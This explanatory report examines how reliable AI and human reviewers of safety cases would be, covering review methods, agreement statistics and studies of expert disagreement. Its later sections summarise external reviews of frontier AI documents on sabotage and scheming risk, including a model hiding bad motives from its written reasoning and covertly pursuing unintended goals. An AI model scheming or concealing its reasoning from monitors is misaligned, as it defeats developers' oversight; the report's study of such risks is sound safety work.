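# How reliable AI reviewers of safety cases and risk assessments would be

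## What does reviewing a safety case involve, and where would an AI come in?

A safety case is a document in which an organisation argues, step by step and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and developers of self-driving cars all write them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, when safety assurance mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules gave companies little reason to examine how their own systems might fail. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003), responsibility in Europe moved back to developers and operators as a result, and they now had to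 argue that their systems were acceptably safe.

A reviewer then has to judge whether a long chain of claims and test results shows that the system is safe enough, which is a much more open-ended task than checking a part against a design rule. Some critics think safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do.

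Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have taken up the idea of safety cases, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention in their safety policies. AI companies also write risk reports, in which they describe the risks their systems pose and explain why they judge those risks acceptable. A risk report may contain the same reasoning as a safety case, but its writer doesn't have to lay it out claim by claim. An AI reviewer is a language model used to find faults in either kind of document, score it or recommend a decision. How much to trust its output depends on what reviewing involves.

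### The parts of the argument

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for a frontier AI model, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument, known in the field as an inability argument, is that the model is too weak to do such harm even if it tries. As evidence, the submitter (the organisation that writes the safety case and wants it accepted) offers capability tests, a report from outside experts who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add. The scope is public access through an online interface, with a margin for about a year of expected improvement, after which the submitter must write a new case. The reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

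Yuan and Kelly give a much smaller skeleton, with one hazard, two sub-claims and one item of evidence for each. Let the hazard be, say, a level-crossing barrier that lifts while a train is still approaching:

- Top claim: the barrier cannot lift while a train is approaching.
  - First sub-claim: the control logic has no state that would lift it. Evidence: a formal analysis, which is a mathematical check of the logic.
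  - Second sub-claim: extensive testing has never produced such a lift. Evidence: the test records.
- Defeater: the tests ran in a simulator whose model of the track sensor is the same one the formal analysis assumed, and that model is wrong.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. This one casts doubt on the step from the two sub-claims to the top claim. The top claim looked strong because two different methods supported it, but the methods share a single point of failure, so the barrier could lift in front of a train even if both sub-claims are true.

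### Kelly's four stages

In 2007, Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, proposed reviewing such arguments in stages. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams, includes his method. The stages run in order of both necessity and difficulty, and a reviewer who cannot complete one has little reason to go on to the next.

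First, the reviewer has to understand the argument by identifying its claims, assumptions, context and evidence, and working out what supports what. This takes little effort with a good diagram but can take a lot with prose. For prose, the standard recommends using coloured highlighters and then redrawing the argument as a diagram, as the "acid test" of whether the reviewer has understood it. Experienced reviewers complain of having to do "industrial archaeology" on documents where the reasoning is hard to find, and whole rounds of comments can be about presentation before anyone gets to the substance.

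The reviewer next checks the argument's form, looking for circular reasoning, claims with no support, and evidence with no visible role. These checks concern only structure, and SCSC suggests that software could do some of them automatically. They can still reveal real problems. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

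In the third stage, the reviewer checks whether the submitter has written enough for a reader to follow every step. This is called "expressive sufficiency". It is narrower than completeness, and a case can meet it and still be wrong. In the barrier example, a reviewer might ask which software version the claim covers, up to what train speed it applies, and why an analysis plus some testing should be enough to establish it.

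Only in the fourth stage does the reviewer attack the argument. Safety arguments are inductive, so the evidence makes the conclusion probable without proving it, and the question is whether it makes it probable enough. SCSC names six things to examine, which for the barrier come out roughly like this:

- Coverage: the conclusion is about all trains, and the tests used only fast ones.
- Dependency: two lines of evidence share a flawed starting point, as in the defeater above.
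- Definition: the claim holds only under conditions so narrow that it is of no use. (The standard's own example is a system that is safe on Tuesdays.)
- Directness: the submitter shows that its engineers followed a good process, when the claim is about the barrier.
- Relevance: the tests were of an earlier version of the software.
- Robustness: the barrier only just meets its target, so a small change in the evidence would sink the claim. A narrow pass on pessimistic assumptions may still persuade more than a wide one on optimistic assumptions.

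A reviewer's own knowledge can defeat an argument in two ways. Rebuttal contradicts a claim directly, as when the submitter says a failure has never happened and the reviewer produces the incident report. Undercutting accepts the facts but shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For example, a driver doing 80 miles an hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, until someone adds that the car is on a private road. An inductive step can always be undercut somehow, so SCSC asks reviewers to use the method with judgement. Raising dozens of clever doubts about a document doesn't by itself help anyone reach a decision about it.

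### What a reviewer can settle from the text

SCSC adds auditing the evidence to the four stages. The reviewer should confirm that every cited item exists and supports what the submitter claims for it. The reviewer should also consider whether the evidence is trustworthy, including how many mistakes it contains, who reviewed it, how competent the people who produced it were, and how well tested their tools were. A reviewer who has only the safety case can't do any of this, or much of stage four.

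| Question about the barrier | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Does every claim have support, without circles? | The text |
| Does the conclusion follow from the sub-claims? | The text, plus knowledge of the field |
| Has the submitter dealt with every hazard in its log? | The hazard log |
| Do the simulator and the analysis share a sensor model? | The simulator's documentation, or its engineers |
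| Does the real sensor behave like the model? | The system |
| Has a barrier of this type ever lifted early? | Incident records, perhaps ones the submitter left out |

The last row, noticing what is missing from an argument, requires extensive knowledge of the domain. SCSC counts it among the hardest parts of a review because there is no limit to what might be missing. A language model may have an advantage because its training data includes more incident reports than any engineer has read. It has no such advantage with the submitter's hazard log, which it can check only if someone provides it.

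The same limits apply to an AI company's documents. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer provides the script for its capability tests along with the results. A reviewer with access to the model could then rerun the tests. A reviewer with only the text learns that the developer looked for dangerous abilities and reports finding none.

Some faults lie in how a submitter produced the document and may not be visible in the text. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names three weaknesses of current practice: confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact, and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They also think that much work on AI safety cases starts too late. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development,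 with testing as one step among many, whereas the argument in the AI cases they examined is mostly that a finished model is safe because nobody found a problem with it. This criticism is fair up to a point, though it partly reflects how little anyone knows about designing a safe model. A case written to justify a decision already taken can therefore pass the first three stages without the reviewer finding a fault.

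### Who reviews now, and what the law asks for

In established industries, a safety case usually goes to several groups in turn. The submitter's own staff review it first, ideally people who didn't help write it. SCSC suggests that they act as the approving authority and ask what they would find unconvincing. An independent assessor may review it next, and then it goes to whoever makes the decision, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes the regulator both reviews and decides. For frontier AI, the outside reviewers are mostly evaluation groups and government institutes that work by agreement with the companies. For example, the nonprofit METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

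The law requires less than this, though the gap is narrowing. Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a developer must publish a report before deploying a frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of third-party evaluators, if it used any, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which KPMG lists as taking effect on 1 January 2027, has no audit requirement either. Legislators had passed one, but it was dropped in later negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

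Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must also report on compliance and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers must also send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk.

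A compliance audit, however, differs from Kelly's fourth stage. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes an auditor confirming that a company met its own standards. Buhl and colleagues insist that the submitter of a safety case must also justify those standards, for instance by showing why a model below the chosen danger threshold is safe enough to release. An auditor in Illinois could find that a company fully complied with a threshold that was set in the wrong place. AI tools will probably be used in compliance work first, since comparing a company's conduct with its written promises is closer to a checklist. If a tool did that work well, a regulator would still know rather little about whether it can judge a safety argument.

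US federal review is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit certain models to a group of agencies 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Britain is debating whether to go beyond that. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Three concern review: no statutory power to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no proof of safety before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and the committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. One of four principles that the Prime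 Minister, Andy Burnham, put to MPs on 30 November was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively, possibly from inside the labs, according to the transcript published by the committee's chair (Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Within a week the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a British law requiring independent tests, arguing that the country could lose access to models built overseas if it acted alone, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. The government prefers to seek an international agreement first.

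Even where governments want independent review, it is unclear who would do it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026, with a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer) describes California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" for this to work. Illinois's third-party oversight starts in 2028, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates leaves about a year and a half to build up auditing expertise. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, recently compared the AI Security Institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. This shortage of reviewers is the main practical argument for using AI reviewers.

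### Four jobs for an AI reviewer

"Using AI to review safety cases" could mean at least four things, and they differ mainly in what happens when the AI is wrong.

The most modest role for an AI is as a checklist aid. The model looks for unsupported claims, missing sections and broken cross-references. This work falls mostly in Kelly's second stage and partly in the third. A human still reads the whole document, so a missed item does little harm unless the human stops checking for what the tool is supposed to cover.

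As a fault-finder, the model proposes defeaters and a human decides which ones hold. The model is then helping with the fourth stage, where the work is hardest and help is most useful. Some false alarms are tolerable because the human can dismiss them, but each one takes time. A fault-finder should be judged by how many serious faults it helps the human find that they would otherwise have missed.

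A human panel is two or more experts who judge the same document. If an AI has a vote on the panel, its opinion counts even when nobody has examined its reasons. The value of its vote then depends on whether it makes mistakes on different documents than the other panelists do. A second AI vote may add very little if the two models have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong about the same documents.

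The last job is sole gatekeeper, where the model's verdict is the decision. If the model passes a document with a serious fault, which is a false acceptance, no later check can catch it. Submitters also have only one reviewer to satisfy, and they can study it. A regulator might end up with this arrangement without choosing it, if its staff have a hundred documents to get through and sign whatever the model recommends. Each of these jobs should require more evidence that the AI reviewer is reliable than the one before, so a good record of finding faults isn't enough to justify using it as a gatekeeper.

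### Agreement, and being right

A reviewer's reliability is easy to confuse with its validity. A reviewer is reliable to the extent that repeated or independent reviews of the same document give the same result, and valid to the extent that the result is right about the document and the system. Researchers measure reliability far more often because they only need to compare two reviews, whereas to measure validity they need to know the right answer.

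The usual statistic for accept-or-reject verdicts is kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 safety cases. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80, so observed agreement is 0.80, which sounds respectable. But each reviewer accepts 80 documents out of 100. If they decided independently at that rate, without so much as opening the files, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the documents and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and

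kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38.

The reviewers have achieved a little over a third of the agreement that chance left open to them. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction makes a large difference when most documents pass. In each row here the two reviewers agree on exactly 80 documents out of 100:

| Pair of reviewers | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
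|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair above | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| One accepts everything, the other accepts 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Each accepts half | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A reviewer who approves every case without reading it can thus reach 80% agreement with a careful expert, so anyone who quotes "80% agreement with human reviewers" for an AI should also give the acceptance rates. As the third row shows, kappa depends on the mix of documents as well as on the reviewers, so a figure from a test set where half the cases are bad will not carry over to a regulator's workload where nearly every case passes.

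When reviewers give scores, the counterpart is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the documents rather than from the reviewers and chance. If differences between documents account for a variance of 4, and differences in reviewers' harshness and chance add another 6, the intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. It also depends on the sample, and will be low for a batch of very similar documents however careful the reviewers are.

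Neither statistic depends on whether the verdicts are correct. Suppose 12 of the 70 documents that both reviewers accepted contain a serious fault in test records that neither reviewer opened. Both reviewers wrongly accepted those 12, but kappa is still 0.38. With an AI reviewer, the gap between agreement and accuracy can be extreme, because the same model run twice on the same file may return almost the same verdict each time, mistakes included. Disagreement is more informative because it sets an upper limit on accuracy, whereas agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum. One of the two reviewers must be wrong on each of the 20 split documents, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong and the reviewers' average accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

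Checking whether a reviewer was right is harder for safety cases than for most things people review. A system with a bad safety case may still run for years without an accident through luck. If the objective is one chance in ten million per year, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, no regulator will ever see enough years to learn from outcomes whether accepting the case was correct. Researchers therefore use two substitutes. They plant faults in a document to see whether reviewers find them, or they compare reviews with the judgement of a human panel, which is a useful standard only to the extent that the experts on it agree.

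## How well do human experts agree when they review the same thing?

One way to measure agreement is to send the same document to two separate groups of reviewers and compare their decisions. Organisations rarely do this because it doubles the work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, did it in 2014 and 2021 with about a tenth of its submissions each time, which was enough papers to measure agreement properly. Research papers differ from safety cases, and a conference has a limited number of places to fill, whereas a regulator could in principle accept or reject everything. But both kinds of reviewer are experts reading a long technical argument.

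### Two committees for one paper

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 programme. They divided their reviewers at random into two committees and had both committees review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. On each committee a paper had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversees the reviews and helps to settle the decision. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the outcome for the 166 papers that completed the process:

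| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. Chance alone would have produced 61% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. People who guessed the result beforehand expected slightly more disagreement, with a median forecast of about 30% against the actual 26%. Researchers were upset that a paper accepted by one committee had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

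By 2021 the conference was getting more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers thought that reviewing had become noisier as it grew. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* by having two committees review the same 882 papers without telling them about the duplication. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, for a kappa of 0.34. This counts 118 papers as agreed rejections because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and without those papers kappa falls to about 0.31. Either way, agreement was much the same as in 2014, so growth doesn't seem to have made it worse.

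Measuring noise in reviews may not always require duplicating them. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates noise from the ordinary review records of another machine-learning conference, ICLR. With three reviewers per paper, its simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS in 2021. A regulator that kept each reviewer's scores might be able to make a similar estimate.

Some of the disagreement at NeurIPS was over borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might reasonably move up or down a category. Counting such near-misses as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. When the two committees disagreed on a paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs what the other committee had written and asked for their reactions. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%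 the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. These cases are the most relevant to safety review, because a committee that misses a bad proof makes the same kind of mistake as a regulator who passes a safety case with a serious fault.

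The two committees' disagreement over ethics flags is even more worrying. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review if it concerned them. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Neither committee flagged 840 of the 882 papers, so they agreed on 843, or 96%, but kappa is only about 0.11. Some of the disagreement arose because the criteria were vague and reviewers were unsure what to flag. A safety regulator whose reviewers seldom raise a serious objection could also see high raw agreement and a low kappa.

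Agreement also depends on the quality of the papers being compared. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee picked out 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked out 25, with only 3 in common. Reviewers seem to do better with weak papers. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found that review scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers they could trace, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging for safety review, where the main task is to catch bad documents. However, the hard cases are well-written documents with one serious fault, and neither experiment shows how well reviewers catch those.

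### Journals and grant applications

Agreement between individual reviewers is usually lower than agreement between committees, which pool several opinions. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 measurements of agreement from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17, about half the figure for the NeurIPS committees. Where the studies used scores, the mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation in scores came from the reviewers and chance.

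Grant applications are in some ways closer to safety cases, because the reviewer has to judge whether a plan will work. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) under the agency's usual procedure. Two ratings of the same application were no closer, on average, than two ratings of different applications. The reviewers' written comments didn't agree on strengths and weaknesses either, and the reviewers didn't agree on how much a given number of weaknesses should lower a score.

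That result probably understates agreement a little. The NIH eventually funded all 25 applications, so they were uniformly good, and this lack of variation keeps the intraclass correlation low. Something similar could happen in safety review if submitters only send polished documents that their own staff have already checked.

Other figures for grants are somewhat higher, though they vary a lot:

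- At the US National Science Foundation, intraclass correlations for nine programmes ran from 0.18 to 0.37, according to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*. The range was 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, in a study of 23,414 ratings.
- *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* puts the reliability of a single reviewer at around 0.2 in several studies, but also mentions one that found 0.80.
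- *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union research scheme, both before and after they discussed the proposals.

It is unclear what the Marie Curie scheme did differently. The study suggests that the high quality of the proposals may have helped, which is odd because a narrow range of quality normally lowers reliability. The statistic may come out higher when all reviewers give high scores, but that is a guess. The study warns that its results are hard to compare with others because the procedures and statistics differ.

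Choosing better-qualified reviewers doesn't obviously improve agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* compared how often pairs of reviewers with more and less expertise agreed on whether an application fell above or below a hypothetical funding line. Both kinds of pair agreed 81–82% of the time on weaker applications and 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones, and the more expert pairs were slightly further apart in their scores. Agreement was higher on weaker applications partly because the unfundable part of the scale was much wider than the fundable part.

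*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data, with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examines whether agreement is related to reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, the features of the application and the depth of the review. Several of these were related to agreement, but most of the effects were small. A study of that size should have had a good chance of finding a simple way to select reviewers who agree, if there is one.

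### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Engineers have run similar experiments on industrial risk and found some very large disagreements. In the ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded from 1998 to 2001, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. They included Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas. The teams visited the site together, received the same documents and saw the answers to each other's questions.

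Each team first looked for hazards by its own method. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, found that the teams' lists differed a great deal in detail, although every team had the most important accidents. Six of the seven then estimated how often a common set of accidents would happen. Their lowest and highest estimates for some of them were:

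| Accident | Lowest, per year | Highest, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-inch pipe breaks | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 12 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| The tank on a truck ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | about 150 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | about 1,400 |
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |
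| A truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | about 25,000 |

For the truck's unloading arm, one team expected an accident about every 270 years and another about every 7 million years.

Many of the causes were mundane. For a leak from the main feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another counted 1,000. One team assumed the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. Only some teams included valves and flanges. They took failure rates from different databases, or different numbers from the same one. The teams were often answering slightly different questions without realising it, and hardly any of these differences were disagreements about how ammonia or steel behaves.

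They also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. One team calculated that a ruptured pressurised tank could kill people up to 570 metres away, while another calculated 3,800 metres. The estimates varied most for a ship's tank spilling onto water, from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. That disagreement did come from a lack of knowledge, because experts had no settled model of how much ammonia would dissolve and how much would evaporate.

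The teams agreed much better on rankings. All six that estimated probabilities ranked the truck tank accident as the least likely on the list. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures each accident would require. It ranked the truck tank accident among the most likely, because that might take only one failure. It ranked the accident with the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, though most of the other teams had put it near the top. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that the seventh team's method doesn't account for how strong each barrier is. A reviewer trained in one method could reject a competent analysis that used the other.

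Large differences in the numbers don't always change the verdict. The organisers had invented a very dense population around the plant so that differences would show up. At a frequency of one accident in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit was 10, so every team that did the calculation found the risk too high. If the limit had been 200, the verdict would have depended on which team did the calculation. Teams may therefore agree on a verdict only because the case is far from the threshold.

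The analysts were also overconfident. In an earlier European exercise on system reliability, the error range each team gave for its own estimate was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. This is a reason to be careful with the confidence intervals in a safety case, which cover the uncertainty its analysts thought of. A second team's estimate would often fall outside them.

These teams wrote their own analyses, whereas a reviewer starts with someone else's. A reviewer who reads that the pipe is 10 metres long may well accept that figure and agree with the result. Two reviewers of the same document would probably agree with each other more than two independent analysts would, but only because both took their assumptions from the submitter.

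### Nuclear operators and their regulators

Most of these studies can't determine who was right. Human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely operators are to make a mistake in an emergency, is an exception because researchers can watch real operators in a simulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported two large tests of this kind. The first, the International HRA Empirical Study, compared predictions with the performance of crews at a simulator in Halden, Norway. Nearly every method had only one team using it, so it was hard to tell whether the method or the team was to blame for a bad prediction.

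The second study, in the US, had nine teams and gave most methods to two teams each. The teams could visit the plant, interview its trainers and watch a crew at work. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams using the same method mostly produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other. That is much closer agreement than in ASSURANCE, though the tasks were also narrower and much more carefully defined. A European benchmark in the 1980s had needed three rounds before different teams' analyses were comparable at all, because nobody had specified how finely to break down each task.

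Four crews then went through the emergencies. All four failed the hardest task, and three failed the next hardest. No crew failed either of the two easier tasks that produced data. Most of the teams got the order of difficulty about right, but many underestimated how hard the hardest task was. All of them correctly identified the easiest task but gave it very different probabilities of failure, apparently because analysts have no agreed figure for how often people make mistakes under good conditions. With so few crews, the study can't show whose probabilities were most accurate.

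Liao and colleagues found that most of the variation within a method came from analysts' decisions about how to apply it. The guidance didn't specify which steps to include, how long each step would take or whether to assume that operators would notice and correct their own mistakes. Some analysts preferred to be cautious. One team's estimate was far off because the team had misunderstood how the task was defined. More thorough analysis tended to improve understanding of the scenario, but it didn't necessarily produce better numbers. A longer, more careful review may therefore be no more accurate, though it is probably more useful to the people who have to fix the plant.

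A smaller study at the NRC is closer to a safety reviewer's job. *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* (2026) gave officials identical packets of information about imaginary plants, in the agency's standard format, and asked for their decisions. In the first part, ten officials with an average of 14 years' experience decided what kind of inspection to send for each of five events. They all agreed on both low-risk events, and about 96% of their answers matched what an expert on the agency's procedures expected.

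In the second part, 13 officials rated the significance of safety problems on a four-colour scale from green to red, with much worse results than in the first part. On a low-risk problem that the researchers designed to be obvious, 58% chose green and 42% chose white, the next colour up. On another low-risk problem, the split was exactly even. Only 64% of answers matched the expected one, while 21% were more severe and 16% more lenient. The officials who gave unexpected answers were almost as confident as the rest.

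The study was small, and a single expert decided the expected answers. In practice, the officials would also have questioned the plant's owner and then met to discuss the case. Still, they were experienced, came from one agency, and used the same packet and written procedure. The researchers suggest that the colour ratings were harder partly because the bands are narrower. If so, a regulator could get more consistent decisions just by using fewer categories, although it would learn less from each decision.

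### Reviews of AI developers' documents

There are only a few detailed public reviews for frontier AI, and they mostly cover different documents. The closest to a duplicate review was of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, which covered the chance that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act against their developers' intentions in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR both reviewed the report. But Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review early on, so any agreement between the two teams is not independent.

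METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each of Anthropic's main claims on the quality of its reasoning, the adequacy of its information and whether METR agrees. METR accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low, largely because the model, Opus 4, wasn't very capable. It had more doubts about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that concealing a bad motive might be a simple task, and that a model could learn to do it without ever writing the motive down. That would also make Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour less trustworthy.

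A reviewer with only the published text couldn't have done all of this. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Even a skilled reader couldn't have found this mistake from the text alone, because Anthropic apparently didn't know about it when it first answered.

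METR's access was also limited, so even this review relied partly on trusting Anthropic. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

The list of faults also changed over time. An earlier draft of METR's review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version had 9 and 3. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed many of the original problems and METR added some new ones. If a researcher tests an AI reviewer by giving it the final report and comparing its findings with METR's final list, the test covers only the faults that remained after two months of correspondence. It may leave out the ones that were easiest to find and fix.

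METR reviewed more Anthropic risk reports in March, May and October 2026. Its verdicts varied on how well the reports supported their conclusions and on how high the risk was, partly because of non-public evidence. These differences are weak evidence about METR's reliability, because the models and the evidence had changed too. To measure reliability, another team would have to review the same report with the same access.

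In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case to learn how an outside review should work. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Its argument was that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

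Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with the developer. Each first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, independently worked out how the model might cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, it built three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's natural bias towards seeing it as safe.

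Barrett and colleagues had basic objections to the scope. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the team had to choose its own threshold. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the developer had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The team judged it as if it supported a deployment decision, but a reviewer who took it for a research paper could reasonably have been less strict.

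The team also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case required concealment. Both were accidents, whereas the safety case was about a model that means to do harm, but they are still good examples because they show that ordinary checks can let through a single disastrous change. This weakens the developer's argument that human oversight would stop all but the most skilled saboteurs.

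Barrett and colleagues thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. They still praised the document for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

The six reviewers' combined notes from the first read-through already contained much of what the review eventually found. How much each person spotted depended on their experience with AI, testing and safety work. The later months added detail and structure, but the team lost a few good points from the first week, including that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do. Comparing the six original lists would be an easy way to measure how often reviewers of a safety case find the same faults, and future teams could do the same with their own lists.

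METR largely accepted the document it reviewed, and Barrett's team found serious gaps in the other one. Differences in strictness or in the quality of the documents may explain some of this, but the teams also asked different questions. METR asked whether the risk was in fact low, and used what it knew about the model from elsewhere. Barrett's team asked whether the document met the standards that safety engineers apply to dangerous systems. A document could easily pass METR's test and fail the other, for instance if its conclusion was true but poorly argued.

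### How much of the disagreement is noise?

None of the studies above had two panels judge the same complete safety case, so they give no kappa for that task. The figures for papers and grants are a rough guide to how much agreement to expect, and the industrial studies show what could go wrong. How worrying the disagreement is depends on where it comes from.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to separate the sources of variation in the 2014 NeurIPS review scores. They modelled each score as the sum of the quality that all the paper's reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. When they fitted this model to about 6,000 scores, the variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. General harshness or generosity therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and the rest is divided almost equally between shared quality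 and personal opinion. Conferences routinely correct for harsh reviewers, but this leaves most of the disagreement in place.

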